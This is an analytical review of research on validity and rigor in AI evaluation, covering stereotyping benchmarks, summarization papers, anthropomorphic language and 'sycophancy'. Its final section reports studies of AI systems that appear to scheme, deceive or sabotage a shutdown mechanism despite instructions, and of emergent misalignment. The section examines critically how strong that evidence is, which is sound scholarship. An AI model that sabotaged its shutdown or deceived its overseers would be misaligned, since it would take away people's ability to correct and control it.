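The missing "inspirational" pattern is a failure of content validity that some other checks could easily have missed. For example, a classifier trained on the same three patterns would have agreed with the annotators, so convergent validity would have looked excellent.

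A failed check often doesn't show whether the definition or the instrument is wrong. Comparing two instruments that use the same definition can help, because any difference in their results must come from the instruments. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say exactly how much evidence is enough. They ask for more when the stakes are high, and for new checks whenever someone uses an instrument in a new setting.

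### What stereotyping benchmarks measure

Many developers test for stereotyping with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) examined four benchmarks made of paired sentences that differ in some detail, such as the group they mention. Some of these benchmarks test language models, which predict words, and others test coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person or thing.

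Blodgett and colleagues found that the benchmarks often did not state clearly what they measured, and they listed many ambiguities and hidden assumptions in the items and scoring. Wallach and colleagues later cited two widely used benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, as examples of skipping the second level of their framework. Both gave only a general definition of a stereotype and left crowd workers to interpret it. The workers may have disagreed, for example, about whether a true generalization can be a stereotype.

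A good score therefore doesn't show that a model is free of stereotypes, and badly written items may account for part of a bad score.

The problem extends beyond stereotypes, even to behavior that sounds easy to count. Courts and companies care whether a model repeats its training data, and to measure this, someone has to decide whether 30 repeated tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough or whether it takes 50, and whether a translation counts.

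### Why practitioners don't use public tests

Researchers have published many instruments for measuring representational harm. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who evaluate systems based on language models at large technology companies, startups, other large companies and a nonprofit. All 12 had run into problems that kept them from using public instruments, and no more than two of them used any one instrument they mentioned.

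They often doubted that an instrument measured the right thing. One found that many samples in a data set meant to reveal gender bias in hate speech detectors just contained words about gender. Half were uncomfortable with using public data sets at all, because a model may have been trained on the test items. All 12 had rejected instruments that did not suit their product, such as tests based on casual chat for a system used at work. Scores were also hard to act on. One said that "you end up with a number" and must then work out when it becomes a problem.

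Better definitions would help with some of this, but the interviews also revealed obstacles unrelated to validity. One company had promised its customers not to send their data outside the company, which ruled out some tools. Licenses kept others from using certain data sets. Some practitioners had no time to search for an existing instrument, so they made their own. One company wanted about 30 test cases that must never fail, and it was unclear how to get those from a large benchmark. Some teams gave low priority to measuring harms they didn't know how to fix.

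Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers publish their definitions, explain what a score of 0.3 or 0.8 means, and build instruments in parts that others can change and run on their own computers. But tailoring a test to one product makes it harder to use for another.

The interviews can't show how common these problems are. The team emailed 73 practitioners it did not know and got one interview, and people who had struggled with public instruments were probably more willing to talk. Several authors had measured such harms in industry and met similar problems. The obstacles are believable, but it would take a survey to show how many companies face them.

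### Objections to the framework

Wallach and colleagues answer several objections they have heard in conversation. One is that current tests have flaws but work well enough, and everyone uses them. They reply that these tests are no longer good enough now that people use AI systems in so many real situations, and that without a shared method nobody can tell which results are comparable. This is a reasonable case for trying the framework, but it would be stronger with examples of companies that made better decisions because of it.

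One objection to checking instruments against labeled data, as other researchers say they already do, is that this tests only one narrow kind of validity. The "inspirational" example supports this objection. If the annotators never thought of that pattern, a classifier can match their labels perfectly and still miss it.

Another objection is that evaluating AI isn't social science. Wallach and colleagues answer that people use these systems for subjective, human tasks, so much of what is worth measuring involves people and society. Their answer is convincing for demeaning text but less so for simpler matters. One practitioner interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had no such difficulty checking whether a system produces phone numbers.

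A harder objection, which the paper does not discuss separately, is that a benchmark might rank systems correctly even if nobody can say what its scores mean. If better systems produce less of every kind of demeaning text, any sensible list of patterns will put them in the same order, and a developer who only wants to pick the best one can ignore the debate about definitions. The invented example of systems A and B shows that this can fail, but how often it fails in practice is an empirical question.

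In *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models*, Porada, Olteanu and colleagues (2024) compared results on seven data sets. The scores were meant to measure how well models perform on new data, but they often varied with how each data set defined coreference and applied that definition. This suggests that definitions can affect comparisons between models, at least on that task. Even if a ranking is correct, a company can't tell from it whether its best system is safe enough to release.

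### Using AI to write the definitions

The most practical objection may be that a careful definition takes a lot of reading and discussion. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, tested whether a language model could do some of this work. The team, which included Wallach but not Olteanu, used OpenAI's o3 in two ways. In one, they asked for a structured definition with a single prompt. In the other, several AI agents reviewed the literature, played a panel of experts, and then drafted and criticized the definition in turn.

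The team tried both methods on hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy (empathy shown by an AI system). For comparison, they rewrote definitions from published papers in the same format. One expert for each concept spent about 15 hours scoring the results from 1 to 5.

| | Single prompt | Several agents | Published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hate-based rhetoric** | | | |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
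| Ease of measurement | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Detail | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Digital empathy** | | | |
| Clarity | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of measurement | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Detail | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The AI definitions mostly scored higher than the published ones, but the comparison favors them because the papers were not written for this format. The agents did no better overall than the single prompt. Their advantage was a record of sources and discussion that people could check.

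The main fault of the AI-generated definitions was inconsistency. One defined a target group by a list of protected characteristics, but its categories for annotators omitted some of them and added migration status, which was not on the list. Annotators would have had no category for some of the people the definition was meant to cover. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

Both experts co-wrote the paper and could often recognize which method had produced a definition. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether the definitions lead to better measurements. They recommend using the definitions as drafts for people to correct, which is still better than having no definition.

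## Judging what AI researchers claim and what they leave out

Companies take many of their AI systems, and the tests for them, from published research. When researchers don't say who a system is for or what could go wrong, a company that adopts it has to start looking for harms from scratch. After the study of NeurIPS impact statements, Olteanu and several groups of colleagues examined what AI researchers leave out of their papers, how they get from results to claims, and which words they choose.

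### What summarization papers leave out

Programs that summarize news, meetings and medical records can get someone's gender wrong, or drop the "allegedly" that kept a sentence from being libelous. *Responsible AI Considerations in Text Summarization Research* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2023) examines how often researchers discuss such problems.

The team searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, for papers from 2020 to 2022 with "summarization" in the title or abstract, and kept the 333 that were mainly about it. For each paper, the team recorded which texts the authors had in mind and which they used, how they judged summaries, whom they mentioned, and what they wrote about limitations and ethics. The team developed its coding rules on 60 papers, with two people reading each. Team members then coded 131 more on their own, and seven paid graduate students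 coded the other 142 on video calls with a team member.

About 76% of the papers mentioned at least one stakeholder, but fewer than half mentioned anyone besides the people who labeled or rated texts for the study. Only 22% mentioned existing or future users. About 63% did not discuss their own limitations, and only 14% had a section on ethics.

Leaving out users also affects how researchers test their systems. Of the 74 papers that mentioned users, 40 aimed to save somebody work, but researchers seldom checked whether the summaries did. About 90% of the 224 papers with new systems relied on scores such as ROUGE, which count the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A summary can match nearly every word and still omit the "not" from "the patient is not allergic to penicillin". Many papers presented their system as general-purpose or named no purpose, and about half of these used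 only news articles.

Even the ethics sections rarely described harm to anyone. Of the 45 papers with an ethics section, 17 mentioned factual errors there, and only six of those described what the errors could lead to.

These figures cover only what researchers wrote, and some may have considered more than they reported. The figures are also old. EMNLP, a large language-processing conference, made a discussion of limitations mandatory in 2023, so fewer papers probably omit one now. One person coded most of the papers, but an ethics section is easy to spot, so coding errors are unlikely to explain a figure as low as 14%. In an earlier study, *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022), Zhou, Blodgett and colleagues interviewed 18 text-generation practitioners and surveyed 61. They similarly found that practitioners often left their goals and assumptions partly or wholly unstated.

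### Impact statements for responsible AI research

Machine learning conferences began asking for impact statements partly because researchers who study AI's effects on society had called for them. But in 2023 the conferences where those researchers publish, such as FAccT, did not explicitly require such statements. In *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023), Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues objected to this double standard.

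Olteanu and her co-authors argue that work meant to reduce harm can also cause it. A team that makes a system fairer may make something that nobody should build look respectable. They cite a satire by Os Keyes and colleagues about improving an algorithm that turns old people into nutritious slurry, where choosing the victims more fairly would not fix the main problem. Research on bias can also distract from the question of whether a system works at all. Researchers in this field make value-laden choices and can fail to imagine the results, just like other researchers, so they owe readers the same disclosure.

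Olteanu and colleagues ask for four statements. Take a study that pays crowd workers to label hateful posts:

- In a *positionality statement*, the researchers explain how their training, experience and goals shaped the study, such as why they looked at some kinds of hate and not others.
- Under *ethical considerations*, they describe how they protected the workers from distress.
- Under *limitations*, they say whose judgement the labels may miss.
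- In an *adverse impact statement*, they consider what could happen after publication, for instance if other teams copy the method and expose many more workers to such posts.

Olteanu and colleagues list several drawbacks of the proposal in their own impact statement. Overworked researchers may treat the proposed statements as a formality. Positionality statements can expose researchers from marginalized groups to prejudice, or reveal authors' identities to anonymous reviewers.

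The case for equal treatment is convincing, but it is less clear that the statements prevent harm. Some NeurIPS authors in the study by Boyarskaya and colleagues met the requirement by listing only benefits, and the ethics sections of summarization papers were mostly about data. A requirement can make researchers write something, but showing that they also change their plans would require comparing projects with and without one.

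### Six questions to put to a paper

Researchers can disclose all this and still claim too much. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS position paper, argues that the AI community defines rigor too narrowly, usually as correct mathematics and statistics, large benchmarks and comparisons with many other systems. But researchers also make choices before they pick a method and after they have their results, and a bad choice at either stage can spoil a technically sound study.

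The ten authors divide rigor into six facets. Their main example of the sixth, taken from Salaudeen and colleagues, is an AI system that scores high on a mathematical reasoning benchmark. Someone could conclude from the score that the system solves textbook linear algebra questions accurately, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

| Facet | Question for any paper | Question about the claim of expert-level reasoning |
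|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | What background knowledge does the work rely on, and is it sound? | What reason is there to think an AI system could reason like an expert? |
| Normative | Which norms and values shaped the work, and are they appropriate? | Why treat human experts as the standard? |
| Conceptual | What are the constructs, and are their definitions clear and justified? | What counts as "mathematical reasoning", and who is an "expert"? |
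| Methodological | Are the methods suitable and correctly applied? | Does the benchmark measure reasoning, or could the system have memorized answers? |
| Reporting | Do the authors present their findings clearly and appropriately? | How did the system score in each branch of mathematics? |
| Interpretative | Do the conclusions follow from the findings? | Does the score support more than the claim about textbook questions? |

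Researchers who try to predict criminality from photographs of faces fail at the epistemic question. They assume that looks reveal character, an idea that other scientists have thoroughly debunked, and careful statistics cannot fix a false assumption. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for nonsense, for factual errors, and for statements missing from the input or from the training data. This is a conceptual problem, because two teams can report hallucination rates that measure unrelated things.

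Reporting choices can reverse a result. Suppose one person has rated 900 films and ten others have rated 10 each. Recommender A predicts 90% of the first person's ratings correctly and 50% of everyone else's, while B predicts 80% correctly for everyone. Averaged over the 1,000 ratings, A scores 86% and B scores 80%. Averaged over the 11 people, A scores about 54% and B still scores 80%. Both averages are correct, but a reader who sees only one won't know there was a choice.

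Some of the same researchers offer a more detailed procedure for the methodological question. In *ECBD*, Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) ask benchmark designers to describe and justify each decision, including which ability they want to measure and how a system's answers provide evidence of it. They examined three well-known benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, and found common design and documentation habits that could make the scores less valid.

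### A proof instead of a score

The mathematics example dates from 2025, and AI has since produced results that people can judge without a benchmark. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On 21 November, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

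This achievement needs no benchmark. The system cannot have memorized the answer, because nobody had one. Judging the result also doesn't require defining "mathematical reasoning" or choosing a scoring rule, since the theorem states exactly what a proof must establish and the computer can check the proof.

A claim about general reasoning ability still requires an inference. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. It would therefore help to know how far Claude gets without an expert, how many other problems it attempted, and how often it failed. The answers would help show how widely and how independently AI can do expert mathematics. There is no longer any doubt that it can do some, and the proof is far better evidence of general reasoning ability than a score on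 textbook questions.

### Is a broader idea of rigor necessary?

Olteanu and colleagues answer three objections. One is that some researchers may consider AI work rigorous enough as long as its methods are sound. They reply that sound methods have not prevented pseudo-scientific assumptions, systems unfit for their purpose, or claims that mislead the public. The face-reading studies prove that sound methods alone can't guarantee good science, but they don't show how common such failures are. A researcher in a more careful subfield could fairly ask for evidence about that subfield.

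Olteanu and her co-authors welcome help from ethicists and social scientists on questions about values and concepts, but point out that AI researchers can't leave these questions entirely to them, because nobody can do AI research without deciding which problem matters and what exactly to study. This is right, but the amount of justification needed varies. One sentence may be enough to explain why someone chose to prove that an algorithm always finishes within a certain time, while someone who sells a hiring system has much more to justify. The six questions apply to both, but the paper has no rule for how much justification each person needs to give.

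The third objection is that this broader idea of rigor is just validity under a new name. The reply is that many of its questions come before validity, because a system can measure a construct exactly as defined even when people reject the definition. This is the weakest of the replies, because Wallach and colleagues' checks of content and consequential validity already cover that case. The broader idea adds more when nobody is measuring anything, such as when a team is deciding whether to build a system.

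No one knows whether the six questions improve research. A conference could find out by giving them to half its reviewers and comparing how many unsupported claims each half catches.

### Text that seems human

Conceptual rigor includes avoiding words that suggest more than a researcher can show, most commonly human terms for machines. AI systems add to the problem by producing sentences such as "I understand" and "I'm sorry". Olteanu and her colleagues call output *anthropomorphic* if people perceive it as human-like.

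For *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 395 outputs from 50 news articles, social media posts and other sources. In each case, someone had described the output as human-like or the exchange as harmful. At least two researchers annotated each output, and the team added sources ten at a time until no new types of expression appeared.

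They identified 19 types. Some are obvious, such as claims to have a body, emotions or a right to privacy. Others are ordinary politeness, hedging, or statements of intention like "I will strive to be more thoughtful". Even a denial can seem human, because a system that produces "I'm just a language model!" appears to be reflecting on what it is. The team also offers five broader things to look for: suggestions of inner states, social position, physical existence, autonomy and skill in communication.

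The collection can't show how common each type is. Microsoft's Bing Chat accounts for 15 of the 50 sources, and the press picked out its strangest conversations. The researchers also marked anything that someone might find human-like, and they did not test how users react.

In *AI Automatons* (2025), Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues call systems intended to imitate humans "AI automatons" to emphasize that they are machines. They sort these systems by what they simulate, what they are for, who controls them and whom they may harm. They count a system as an automaton based on what its developers intend, so that nobody has to settle first how good the imitation is.

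The purpose of simulating people can matter more than the quality of the simulation. A simulated customer might help a shop assistant practice, stand in for a real customer who has delegated a task, or replace the people who would have answered a survey. Better models may correct a simulation that misrepresents a group's opinions. But if a company surveys simulated disabled people instead of real ones, the real ones lose their say in the product, however accurate the simulation is.

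### Editing the human-like parts out

If human-like text misleads people, developers could try to remove whatever makes it seem human. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 papers and found that 11 proposed such changes, but only five tested whether the changes worked. To collect more ideas, they showed 350 people in the United States four exchanges each with a language model. The participants marked the words that seemed human-like, explained why, and rewrote the text to make it less human-like. Two people worked on each of the 700 exchanges.

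At least one of the two found human-like behavior in about 80% of the exchanges. They saw signs of feelings or opinions in 46%, social skills in 42%, cognitive abilities in 40%, a sense of self in 38% and physical actions in 18%. Some also found mistakes human-like, because they expected machines to be correct. These shares are probably higher than in everyday use, since the task was to look for human-like words.

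Cheng and colleagues sorted the edits into 28 types, 13 of which they had not found in earlier papers. Participants removed "I", apologies, advice and follow-up questions, and some made the text sound like a robot from a film. The edits sometimes contradicted each other. People removed "maybe" because doubt seemed human, but added it elsewhere so the system would not seem to hold an opinion. One participant changed the system's claim to have been "a young teenager from 2008 to 2012" to "a young AI" in those years, which still implies that the system was once young.

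A company therefore can't just delete a list of phrases. Removing "maybe" could make users trust a wrong answer more, which is one of the harms the edits are meant to prevent. The study lists edits to test, and finding out which ones help will take experiments with readers.

### The argument over "sycophancy"

Researchers' own words can also make systems seem human. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained of constant flattery. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) used the common name for this behavior. A human sycophant flatters people to get something from them, and in October 2025 Olteanu objected to the term "AI sycophancy" because it implies an intention that AI systems lack.

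The usual reply is that the word "sycophancy" can name a pattern of behavior without implying a motive. Du, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, define AI sycophancy as a tendency to validate users excessively or uncritically, which a researcher can observe without knowing the intentions behind it. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe sycophancy by how people perceive the output. They think human terms have often been useful but that the field relies on them too much.

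They also measured the trend. For a sentence about a model or system, a language model estimates how well a human pronoun would fit in place of the system's name, compared with "it":

*A* = log [ P("he" or "she") / P("it") ].

A positive score means the sentence reads as if it were about a person. The share of abstracts in the ACL Anthology with at least one such sentence rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. The score doesn't measure whether the authors believed what their wording implied.

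Olteanu's objection stands without proof that AI systems have no intentions, because a test of flattery provides no evidence that they do. The word "sycophancy" may also suggest the wrong remedy. Ibrahim and Cheng warn that people may try to fix it with prompts about independence, as if the system lacked self-confidence.

But a definition like Du and colleagues' avoids most of this, at least for readers who see it. A bigger problem for research is that people use "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with false statements, praising users too much or withholding criticism, and a system could do one of these without the others. "Excessive agreement" would be a more neutral name, but it would need a definition just as much.

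### Safety research and speculation

The choice of words matters much more for "deception" or "self-preservation", because governments may act on claims that AI systems do such things. In a footnote to *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu and colleagues list among their motives a worry about "growing pockets of research motivated by hypothetical, speculative settings". They do not name the research or argue the point there.

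In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) examine studies of AI systems that appear to deceive, scheme or resist being switched off, and distinguish three kinds of evidence. *Behavioral* evidence shows what a model does, such as how often it agrees with a false belief. *Functional* evidence shows what this leads to, such as users becoming surer of their mistakes. *Causal-mechanistic* evidence shows why the model does it, through experiments that change the suspected cause and rule out other explanations. They argue that researchers often have only behavioral evidence but use words that suggest they have causal-mechanistic evidence.

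In one study, models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow it. Other researchers later traced much of this behavior, which had looked like self-preservation, to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves badly in general. When they scored the same answers in several ways, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the cutoff and which AI model judged the answers. Even when they trained a model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and design, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, so a 6% rate in another study may reflect very little real misalignment.

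Safety researchers have a good reason to start work before the evidence is strong. If a danger would cause a loss *L* and a precaution costs *C*, a precaution that works is worth taking whenever the probability of the danger is above *C*/*L*, or one in a thousand if the loss is a thousand times the cost. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for proof can be a way of doing nothing, as when calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the damage was apparent. They accept that behavioral evidence can justify monitoring, further study and incident reports. They object to describing uncertain findings as settled, which would make the danger look more probable than it is and could take attention away from other dangers that need it.

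Olteanu's work supports part of this defense. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford criticized researchers for failing to imagine harm, and AHA! generates examples of possible harms from systems that do not exist. So a hypothetical setting is not enough reason to object to safety research. An invented loan system is easier to check against experience than an invented superintelligence, because banks already reject people by mistake, but the difference is only in how much we know. In both cases, researchers can state their assumptions, define their terms and say what would prove them wrong.
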